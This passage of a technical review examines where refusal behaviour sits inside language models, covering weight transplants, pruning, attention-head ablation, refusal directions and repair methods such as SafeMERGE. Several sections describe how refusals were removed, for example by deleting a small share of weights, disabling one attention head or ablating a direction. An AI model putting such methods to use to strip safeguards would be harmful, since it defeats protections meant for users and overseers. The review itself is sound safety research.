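*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) applies the test to refusal with two pairs of models. In the first pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. The donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. In the second pair, the recipient is Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, made by training Llama's instruct version on safety data. If that recipient is the pretrained release, the difference between the two models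 includes all of Llama's instruction training.

The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, up to 30 from each of three collections (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench). For the RealSafe pair, they later built a larger set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in the same way. They read every answer by hand and counted only explicit refusals on grounds of harm. Because of the filter, the recipient starts at 0 and the donor at 100, so a hybrid's count measures how much of the gap the copied weights close, not how often the hybrid would refuse ordinary harmful prompts.

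The counts are also noisy. Zong and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Three different searches ended at the same RealSafe hybrid, with all its MLP weights copied. They tested it on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench after each search, and it refused 3, 3 and 6 of them. That gap is as large as any between the three searches at earlier stages, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that the benchmark used for a search affects over-refusal on OR-Bench.

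### MLP weights against attention weights

The first comparison copied all the attention matrices, all the MLP matrices, or everything in one half of the network. The table gives the number of harmful prompts refused, out of 30 except where it says 100:

| Pair and prompts | Attention | MLP | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
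| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| RealSafe, larger set (of 100) | 8 | 61 | 24 | 44 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every case. On the larger set, the difference between 61 and 8 is far too large to attribute to chance. The MLP weights also transferred most of the over-refusal. With them, the model refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 with the attention weights.

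The contrast is less clear once one accounts for the number of weights. In the Qwen architecture that the RealSafe pair uses, each layer has about 204 million MLP weights and 29 million attention weights, so the attention weights of all 28 layers number roughly as many as the MLP weights of four. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights of four layers at a time, they counted between 4 and 13 refusals out of 100, depending on the layers. The 8 refusals for attention fall in the middle of that range. The MLP weights carry more refusal in total, but this pair offers little evidence that they carry more per weight.

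A count of 8 may also be close to the noise floor. Copying everything in the first five, the middle five or the last five layers gave 8 too. A prompt passed the filter if the recipient answered it once, so the recipient might refuse several of the 100 on a second run even without a transplant. Rerunning the unmodified recipient would show how many.

Attention weights may matter much more once the donor's MLP weights are in place. The hybrid with those MLP weights refused 61 prompts, while the donor refused all 100 when the researchers selected them. Apart from sampling noise, the other 39 refusals must come from the donor's attention weights, embeddings, rescaling weights and output matrix. The experiment does not separate these, so swapping in the attention weights last could add up to 39 refusals, compared with 8 when they are swapped in first.

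In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) transplanted activations instead of weights. They ran the same text through a safety-trained model and a version without that training, and at every token replaced the activations of selected MLP neurons in the second with those from the first. Replacing 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of the gain in safety score on their main test set, while replacing random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This can't settle whether refusal sits in the MLP or attention parts, however, because they had applied the safety training only to the MLP parts.

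The location of transferable refusal differs between the two model pairs. In the Llama pair, nearly all of it is in the first half of the network. In the RealSafe pair, the second half transferred almost twice as much refusal as the first on the larger set.

### Adding blocks of four layers

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four consecutive layers, giving seven blocks for RealSafe and eight for Llama. They ran a greedy search over the blocks for each pair and prompt collection. The search starts with the single block that yields the most refusals, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining block yields the most refusals alongside those already chosen, until every block is included.

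Block 3, which covers layers 8 to 11, came first in all six searches. In four of them, it beat the next block by one refusal. In the other two, it tied with other blocks on refusals and won on a second count, of safe answers that were not explicit refusals. In one of those ties, Llama on SGXSTest, every block scored zero refusals. The agreement between searches is better evidence than any of the margins, because six independent searches over equally good blocks would all pick the same one about once in 25,000 tries. On the larger set, block 3 again came first, with 13 refusals against 11 for block 6. It is probably the best single block, but it closes only 13% of the gap and is in the half of the RealSafe network that transfers less.

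The search on the larger set shows how the blocks combine:

| Block added | Layers | Refusals when copied alone | Change when added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 13 | +13 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 to 19 | 4 to 7 | +16 | 29 |
| 6 | 20 to 23 | 11 | +13 | 42 |
| 7 | 24 to 27 | 7 | +10 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 8 | +2 | 54 |
| 4 | 12 to 15 | 4 to 7 | +10 | 64 |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | −3 | 61 |

Block 5 did little alone but added 16 refusals once block 3 was in place. At each step, the search adds the block that gains the most refusals. The fifth step added block 2 for a gain of 2, so block 4 would have gained at most 2 at that point. At the sixth step, with block 2 in place, block 4 added 10.

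Zong and colleagues rely more on the fall at the end, from 64 to 61, and on similar falls in five of the six smaller searches. These falls are weak evidence because the largest was from 24 to 19 out of 30, and the same hybrid had varied by 3 out of 30 between runs. Greedy search also tends to produce such a fall. At each step it reports the highest of several noisy counts, which favours lucky ones, but at the last step only one block is left to choose.

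The Llama pair provides stronger evidence that the blocks' effects are not additive. On TwinPrompt, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while copying all eight together produced 21. Block 6 produced none alone, but when the search added it last, the count rose from 12 to 21.

This is a serious problem for any method that scores layers one at a time, because each score estimates the effect of changing one layer while the others stay fixed, and a repair may change 30 matrices together. In the Llama pair, a ranking of single blocks would have put block 6 in joint last place. A developer could get more relevant scores by restoring every layer, then returning one layer at a time to its fine-tuned weights and checking which refusals disappear. In the RealSafe pair, that test would have shown that leaving out block 1 loses no refusals. The test would still miss a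 pair of layers that can each compensate for the other's absence, so the final selection needs to be tested separately.

Restoring individual layers gave no simpler a pattern than restoring whole blocks. In block 3 of RealSafe, restoring layer 8 alone gave 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three collections. Adding layer 9 lowered these to 2, 3 and 2. Layers 8 and 10 together gave 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as the whole block, but none on SGXSTest. These reversals could reflect real interactions between layers, but with so few refusals they could equally be noise.

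On the larger set, the number of harmless prompts refused rose throughout the search, from 1 to 2, 7, 14, 18, 23 and finally 33. The intermediate figures may not belong to the same hybrids as the refusals in the table, because the paper lists a different order of blocks for the harmless prompts. The TwinPrompt results avoid this problem. The hybrid with six blocks correctly refused 24 of 30 harmful prompts and mistakenly refused 9 of 30 harmless ones, while the hybrid with all seven refused 19 and 11. Stopping early may therefore have both increased correct refusals and reduced mistaken ones. For Llama, only five harmless TwinPrompt prompts passed the filter, too few to support the paper's suggestion that this donor's refusals are more selective.

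### Removing weights instead

Before these transplants, researchers mostly located refusal by deleting weights and checking whether it survived. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight w in Llama-2 chat models by

I = |w · ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w became zero. They computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores destroyed the refusals, but it also cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375 on those tests, so the model had simply stopped working.

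They therefore deleted only weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing under 3% of the weights this way raised the share of harmful prompts answered without a refusal phrase from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Some of that rise could come from incoherent answers, which also contain no refusal phrase.

A second version is more convincing on this point. It removes output directions from each matrix that matter for refusals and are orthogonal to those that matter for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusals. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful prompts while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Wei and colleagues also found that the weights important for refusals and those important for ordinary tasks overlapped less in the MLP parts than in the attention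 parts.

The whole-layer removal test that *SoK* applied to Llama-2-7B goes back to *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024). Their version of the test pointed to layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. They caution that some early layers are also crucial for understanding the prompt.

Their own editing experiment shows that these layers are not the only place a developer can make a repair. They trained one layer of Mistral-7B at a time to produce refusals, then attacked the model with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 12.3% after they edited layer 4, and to 19.0% after they edited layer 13, which was not among the safety layers. Editing layer 26 lowered it only to 78.4%.

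Deleting a neuron can make it seem more or less important to safety than it is. According to *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, setting a neuron to zero sends later layers a signal they would not normally receive, which can cause failures unrelated to safety. The study uses the neuron's average activation instead. It also repeats its search after each round, because backup neurons can take over from disabled ones and make the disabled neurons look unimportant.

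### Attention heads that refusal needs

Some deletion studies seem to contradict the transplants by placing refusal in attention. Each attention part has several heads, which read earlier tokens independently. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled heads by shrinking their query or key weights almost to zero, which makes a head attend equally to every token it can see. Disabling one head of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the share of harmful prompts the model answered by 63 percentage points on one prompt set and 58 on another. Shrinking the value weights of the heads that ranked highest under that test changed the share by at most 3 points on either set. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found refusal concentrated in a few heads, and proposes training that spreads it across more.

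Zhou and colleagues then ran the opposite transplant, putting the base model's attention weights into the aligned Llama-2 and leaving the other weights unchanged. The hybrid stayed almost as safe as the aligned model. Refusal in Llama-2 thus depends on attention heads, but those heads work nearly as well with their pretrained weights. Deletion can identify parts that refusal needs even if safety training didn't change them, while a transplant can only identify parts in which the two models differ.

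Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose a mechanism that fits both results. MLP neurons work on one token at a time, so attention heads have to bring forward the information that a harmful word appeared earlier in the request. MLP neurons then strengthen this signal, and other attention heads, mostly later ones, help turn it into a refusal. To find the detecting heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "model", and measured how much more the last token attended to the harmful word than to the harmless one. Disabling these heads reduced the later heads' contribution to refusal, and disabling the MLP neurons reduced it even more.

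### Repairs that never touch the MLP weights

In Hsu and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA adapted and repaired only the query and value matrices. This repair can work even though it doesn't change the MLP weights, which transferred most of the refusal in Zong and colleagues' study.

If fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices, the model still has the aligned model's MLP weights, and undoing the whole update would restore every refusal. The relevant transplant result is therefore the rise from 61 to 100 refusals from adding the donor's remaining weights to its MLP weights. The 8 refusals from transplanting attention weights are not the relevant comparison, because that recipient had no safety training. According to Chu and colleagues, the fine-tuned attention no longer delivers the right information to MLP neurons that would still respond to it.

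Attention updates can even add refusals that the aligned model lacked. After Djuhera and colleagues blended part of a safe model's LoRA update into Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave fewer unsafe answers than before any fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found another sign that the refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. Starting the fine-tuned model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase could cut the success rate of harmful requests by 50% without changing any weights, and a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

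Zhou and colleagues' swap raises a doubt about how these repairs choose their matrices. If Llama-2 refuses almost as well with its base attention weights, then the alignment difference V for a query or value matrix is a change that refusal hardly depends on. The harm must then come mostly from what fine-tuning added, rather than from the loss of what alignment training had put there. Shrinking or replacing the update would help in either case, but comparing it with V may be a poor way to decide which updates to shrink.

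The argument for repairing attention alone also holds only if fine-tuning left the MLP weights unchanged. Many developers adapt all seven kinds of matrix, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did, or train every weight in the model. Restoring only the query and value matrices would then leave the damaged MLP weights in place, and the RealSafe and Llama transplants suggest that much of the lost refusal would not return.

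## Do the methods find the same safety region?

If refusal has a stable location, different methods should find it in the same layers. The table below groups the reported depths by model family. Two of its sources, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), compute refusal directions as Arditi and colleagues did and report the layer whose direction worked best.

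Lee and colleagues measure a transition depth. They run the same text through the original model and a version damaged by harmful fine-tuning, then replace the damaged model's hidden state after one chosen layer with the original's. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which this replacement restores at least half of the recoverable refusal.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers reported | Relative depth | Evidence |
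|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6 to 14 | 19–44% | Diverging hidden states, then scaling (safety-layers paper) |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 to 12 | 6–38% | Removing layers (*SoK*) |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4 to 6 | 13–19% | Removing layers (layer-specific editing) |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 38–50% | Most selective neurons (*Tripwire*) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 to 11 | 25–34% | Best MLP block to transplant (Zong and colleagues) |
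| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 34% | Best refusal direction (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | Best refusal direction at the end of the prompt (Yamaguchi and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 53% | Transition depth (Lee and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 8 to 11 | 29–39% | Best MLP block to transplant (Zong and colleagues) |
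| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 17 | 61% | Best refusal direction at the end of the prompt (Yamaguchi and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 to 21 | 54–75% | Most selective neurons (*Tripwire*) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | Transition depth (Lee and colleagues) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 39 | 81% | Transition depth (Lee and colleagues) |

Every Llama entry lies in the first 53% of the network, and most fall between a fifth and a half of the way through. Beyond that, the entries agree only loosely. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the ranges 4 to 6 and 12 to 16 have no layer in common. Even when two ranges overlap, this is weak evidence of agreement, because wide ranges often overlap by chance. A run of nine layers and a run of five, placed at random in a 32-layer network, would share at least one layer about 43% of the time.

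Most of the Qwen entries lie past the middle of the network. The transplant is the exception, although in that pair the second half transferred more refusal overall than the first.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A transition depth of 17 shows that the first 18 layers of the original model are together enough to produce most refusals. It does not show that layer 17 itself produces them, and it is compatible with a band at layers 6 to 14. The transition depth also depends on how much the training damaged the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 38% of the model's depth after training on five harmful examples and 53% after 100. These figures are coarse because Lee and colleagues tested only eight layers per model.

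The location may also depend on the kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies refusals to answer questions about events after a model's training data ends. A probe separated these refusals from wrong answers best at layer 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, among their deepest layers, and at layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Four methods, ten sets of harmful prompts

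Comparisons between studies mix differences in models, prompts and methods. Li, Su and colleagues held the model and method fixed and changed only the harmful prompts. They argue that a real safety region is a property of the model, so a method should find the same region whichever harmful prompts it uses. They tested four methods with ten sets of prompts. For three of the methods, they measured the agreement between the ten regions as intersection over union (IoU):

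IoU = (weights or neurons in all ten regions) / (weights or neurons in at least one region)

They then removed from each region whatever the same method also marked as important for ordinary instructions, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning scores: SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
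| Pruning scores: Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| Safety layers | Runs of transformer layers | No region identified | No region identified |

Most settings gave an IoU between 0.28 and 0.72, but NLSR on Mistral-7B gave 0.01. NLSR trains a LoRA update for extra safety on each set of prompts and marks the largest entries in the update's two thin matrices. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so the marked entries could differ even when the updates are similar. This might explain part of the low score.

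Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the data. However, the IoU of ten regions can be low even when they share most of their weights. For example, suppose ten regions of equal size have 80% of their weights in common, and the other 20% of each region appears in no other. Taking the size of one region as 1, the intersection is 0.8 and the union is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the IoU is only 0.29. More generally, for ten regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.28 means that all ten share between 30% and 80% of each region, and an IoU of 0.72 means that they share between 74% and 96%. By comparison, ten random selections of 1% of the weights would almost certainly have none in common.

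A larger problem is that much of what the regions share may not be about safety. In Llama-2-7B, removing the weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions lowered one SNIP overlap (IoU) from 0.29 to 0.18, which can happen only if the removed weights came disproportionately from the shared part. SNIP, the score that Wei and colleagues used, also grows with the size of a weight, so large weights tend to score highly on any text. A useful comparison would be the overlap between ten regions found from ordinary instructions alone. If those regions overlapped as much, the method would mostly be finding weights that are important in general.

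The source of the prompts also affects the overlap. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of the ten prompt sets came from one public collection, and the tenth was the set the method's inventors had used. When Li, Su and colleagues started with the inventors' set and added the others in turn, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to have settled. When they added the inventors' set last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. Repeated samples from one collection can therefore make a region look more stable than it is.

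### The failed replication of the safety-layers method

Li, Su and colleagues could reproduce only the first stage of the safety-layers method, the comparison of hidden states. The second stage sets the boundaries by scaling layers and counting refusals. The original counting code was not available, so they wrote a keyword matcher and also used GPT-4 as a judge. One author labelled 100 answers from each model by hand. GPT-4 agreed with these labels more closely than the matcher did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.70 to 0.93.

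Neither counter reproduced the published refusal count for the unscaled Llama-2. For Phi-3, where the method uses the minimum count, the lowest count seemed to be at the last layer, far from the published boundary at layer 15.

Li, Su and colleagues then replaced the 731 harmless queries with two other sets of the same size. In Llama-2, the refusal counts had several peaks, which put the upper boundary at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 instead of the published 14. In Llama-3, the candidates were layers 13, 16 and 28, compared with the published 12. They kept the lower boundary that the first stage suggested, so they did not test it. A developer can therefore rely on the finding that hidden states diverge in the middle layers, but has little reason to protect layer 14 but not layer 16.

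### Does V mark a safety subspace?

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE assume that the alignment difference V already marks the directions that matter for safety, rather than using prompts to search for a region. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, and on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data.

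For each matrix, they ranked V's output directions by strength and kept only the part of the update along the strongest ones. One control used the same number of V's directions, chosen at random, and another used directions from a random matrix. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

For Llama-2-7B, the full harmful update raised mean harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. The part along the strongest half of V's directions raised it to 2.61, which is 52% of the full increase. The table gives this share for all five models, calculated from the published scores, together with the same share for the gain in mathematics:

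| Model | Mathematics, strongest half | Mathematics, random half | Harmfulness, strongest half | Harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |

The strongest directions preserved more of both effects than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions changes behaviour strongly, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

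In four of the five models, the strongest directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harmfulness than for mathematics. This may indicate some link with safety, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose by only seven points, so rounding alone could change its shares considerably. When the researchers kept half the directions of the contaminated updates instead, the advantage for harmfulness almost disappeared in both Llama models. If the link is real, Safe LoRA's projection would keep the more harmful part of an update, because it gives most weight to V's strongest directions. The repair would then have to work for some other reason, such as making the update smaller.

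They also tried the reverse on the contaminated models, removing the part of the update along V's strongest directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as with random directions, but accuracy in mathematics, the newly learned skill, fell faster. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they repeated both kinds of projection on ten layers, one at a time, and found no layer in which safety could be separated from learning.

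They also measured how much of an update's energy lay along V's strongest directions. For both useful and harmful updates, this share grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. When the energy is spread this evenly, the projection score ρ depends only on the shape of V, so a useful update and a harmful one would get about the same score in any given matrix.

That conclusion may not hold for LoRA, because Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, and a low-rank update may spread its energy less evenly. A small excess along V's few strongest directions would also barely show in their energy measurements, although ρ gives those directions the most weight. A developer could check by scoring a harmless and a harmful LoRA update on the same matrices.

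Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the dominant directions of the updates. They expected the harmful update to overlap most with the alignment difference, since harmful training undoes alignment. Instead, the useful and harmful updates were more alike, and the overlap between the alignment difference and the harmful update was not the largest in any layer of any model. The comparison favours the useful and harmful pair, because both fine-tunes started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas a company had produced the alignment difference in a separate and much larger training run.

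They repeated the tests with a narrower V from base models tuned only on safe answers. Again, the pair they had expected to overlap most did not, but those tuned models were hardly safe. The Llama-2-7B version still had a mean harmfulness of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for its base model.

### Evidence that safety can be separated

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no ordinary data. LoRA training cut the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 18.3% to 0.45% in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the weights on the same data stopped nearly every jailbreak but cut the MMLU score to 9.3. In manual checks, models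 trained this way often refused harmless requests.

To explain the difference, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each safety update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix, and recorded the largest similarity between a direction from the update and one from the original. It was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA updates for finance and code were less orthogonal to the original weights than the safety update was, and damaged general performance more.

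A similarity below 0.1 would be expected even from an update that ignored the original matrix, because two random sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a largest similarity of about 0.04. The contrasts with full training and with other subjects are therefore more informative. Eight directions are also a small part of a matrix that may have thousands, and the model's abilities may depend on the others too.

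The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with V and with other updates. Suppose the original matrix acts mainly along a first axis, and a safety update and a mathematics update both act along a second. Each update is orthogonal to the original matrix, but the updates are parallel to each other, so removing the second axis would remove both. The LoRA result shows that developers can add refusals with a small update and at little cost, but not that they can extract the safety training already spread through a released model.

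Other evidence also suggests some stability. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports the same best layer for the refusal direction before and after instruction training in all three models it examined: layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 13 in Qwen1.5-0.5B and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the top-ranked refusal features for 11 sets of prompts, which range from hate speech to unanswerable questions. Any two sets shared between 2,285 and 2,878 of their top 3,000 features, an IoU of 0.62 to 0.92. However, a high overlap is easier to reach between two sets than among ten.

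Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but dispute the stronger claim that such directions form a safety-specific subspace that stays in place when the model is fine-tuned. Steering activations in one fixed model requires only the weaker claim, while a repair based on V relies on something closer to the stronger one.

Li, Su and colleagues likewise present their results as a diagnosis of consistency, and say the results do not cancel the benefits the methods have shown in particular settings. This is reasonable, because several different sets of weights may work and a repair needs only one. Editing either layer 4 or layer 13 of Mistral-7B, for example, made it much harder to jailbreak. But if many sets work, success with one is no evidence that the method found where safety resides. A random set of the same size might have worked as well,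 and only a direct comparison can rule that out.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters that are dense, meaning every token uses all the weights. The overlap study goes up to 13 billion parameters and the test of V up to 7 billion. Two of the activation studies included models above 30 billion, with Arditi and colleagues reaching 72 billion and Cao and colleagues 32 billion. Neither tested whether a method would pick out the same weights from different prompts at that size. Li, Su and colleagues list the effect of model size as an open question.

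Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP part of a layer with several, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Recording which experts the router chooses for harmful prompts is one way to look for "safety experts". *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that experts found this way did not predict which directions would steer refusal effectively. One possible reason is that the router's choices reveal the experts that detect harm, while steering works through those that produce the refusal. The paper also suggests that the MLP parts control refusals learned in training, and the attention parts control refusals that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) calls for. A repair for such a model would have to choose among experts as well as layers.

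Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and refusal can also be located in that text. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain, using three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. In all four, fixing the chain made it much more predictable whether the model would refuse. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the opening sentence could determine the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied when the chain opened with an attempt to work out how someone might do it, and always refused when the chain opened with the observation that someone was asking how to do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

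The best layer depends on which tokens the researcher reads. In the same DeepSeek model, it was layer 15 for the end of the prompt and layer 23 for the chain of thought. The directions were tested on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. Removing the layer 23 direction raised the mean compliance score to 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the layer 15 direction. In the distilled Qwen model, removing the direction from the end of the prompt worked better than removing the one from the chain of thought (0.82 against 0.71). These removals typically lowered the models' performance on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so a single direction isolates refusal less cleanly in these models than in ordinary chat models.

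The idea of a safety layer is harder to apply to recurrent-depth models. They pass the hidden state through the same layers several times, so restoring one of those layers would change the computation at every loop. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) covers models of 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters. With a single loop, three of them kept 13%, 35% and 72% of the refusal behaviour they showed at full depth.

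## Selecting matrices by threshold and blending them: SafeMERGE

Safety can be repaired without knowing in advance where in the model it resides. SafeMERGE, developed by Djuhera and colleagues, scores every adapted matrix after fine-tuning and blends a small proportion of refusal-trained weights into those that score low. They presented it at a workshop in 2025 with tests on two models, and later extended the tests to four.

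### The procedure

The developer needs the aligned model and its base version, and works through five steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the task with LoRA. This gives a task update ΔW_f for each adapted matrix.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the aligned model on 100 to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. This gives a safe update ΔW_s for each of the same matrices.
3. For each matrix, compute the projection score ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f), where C is built from the alignment difference V.
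4. Select the matrix if ρ is below the threshold τ. Otherwise leave its task update alone.
5. Replace the update of each selected matrix with a blend:

ΔW = α·ΔW_f + (1 − α)·ΔW_s

Suppose V is diag(2, 1) for two adapted matrices, τ is 0.85 and α is 0.8. The first matrix has the task update diag(1, 0), which scores 1, so it stays unchanged. The second has the task update diag(1, −2), which scores 0.8, so the method selects it. If its safe update is diag(1, 3), the blend is 0.8·diag(1, −2) + 0.2·diag(1, 3), or diag(1, −1). This keeps the first entry of the task update and halves the second.

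The selection does not depend on the safe update, because ρ is computed only from the task update and V. A matrix may therefore score above τ and receive none of the safe update, even if refusal training made a large and useful change to it.

Step 2 takes the most compute, but the developer can reuse the safe model for other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues trained four versions of this model, on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and kept the safest.

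The "layers" that the method merges are single query and value matrices. The table gives the threshold that worked best for each model and the number of matrices merged:

| Aligned model | Adapted matrices | Best τ | Matrices merged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 0.70 | 28 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 0.75 | 29 | 45% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 56 | 0.65 | 34 | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56 | 0.70 | 34 | 61% |

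Merging 28 matrices in Llama-2 could therefore affect as few as 14 of its 32 layers or as many as 28. SafeMERGE reports how many matrices fall below each threshold but not which ones, so it doesn't show whether they cluster at the depths where other studies place refusal. It also doesn't separate query matrices from value matrices. In Llama-3.1 a value matrix has a quarter as many rows as a query matrix, and ρ depends on the shape of V, so a single threshold might select mostly one kind. Listing the 64 scores in order of depth would answer both questions.

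### Blending updates or blending their factors

LoRA stores each update as a product, ΔW = BA, of a tall matrix B and a wide matrix A. The formula in step 5 blends the products. A developer could instead blend the two Bs, blend the two As, and multiply the results, which keeps the stored update small. It is a different operation:

[αB_f + (1 − α)B_s]·[αA_f + (1 − α)A_s] = α²·B_fA_f + (1 − α)²·B_sA_s + α(1 − α)·(B_fA_s + B_sA_f)

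*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) sets out this expansion to explain why it merges products. The last two terms, called cross terms, combine the output directions of one update with the input directions of the other. No training produced either combination. A variant described in *Mostly Reading* (2026) scales the factors by square roots instead, which gives each original update its intended weight but leaves the cross terms in. With α = 0.8, the three versions weight the terms as follows:

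| What is blended | Task update | Safe update | Each cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Factors, weighted by α and 1 − α | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Factors, weighted by √α and √(1 − α) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The second row is the worrying one for a safety repair, because the safe update gets a fifth of its intended weight and the cross terms may not make up for that.

Blending the factors also makes the result depend on how each update happens to be factored, which is determined by the random starting values of training. Suppose B and A are single numbers, with task factors 2 and 3 and safe factors −1 and 4, so the updates are 6 and −4. Blending the products with α = 0.8 gives 4.0. Blending the factors gives 1.4 and 3.2, whose product is 4.48. But 1 and −4 are equally good factors for the safe update, and with those the blended factors are 1.8 and 1.6, whose product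 is 2.88. The problem disappears if both updates share the same A, because blending the Bs with weights α and 1 − α is then the same as blending the products.

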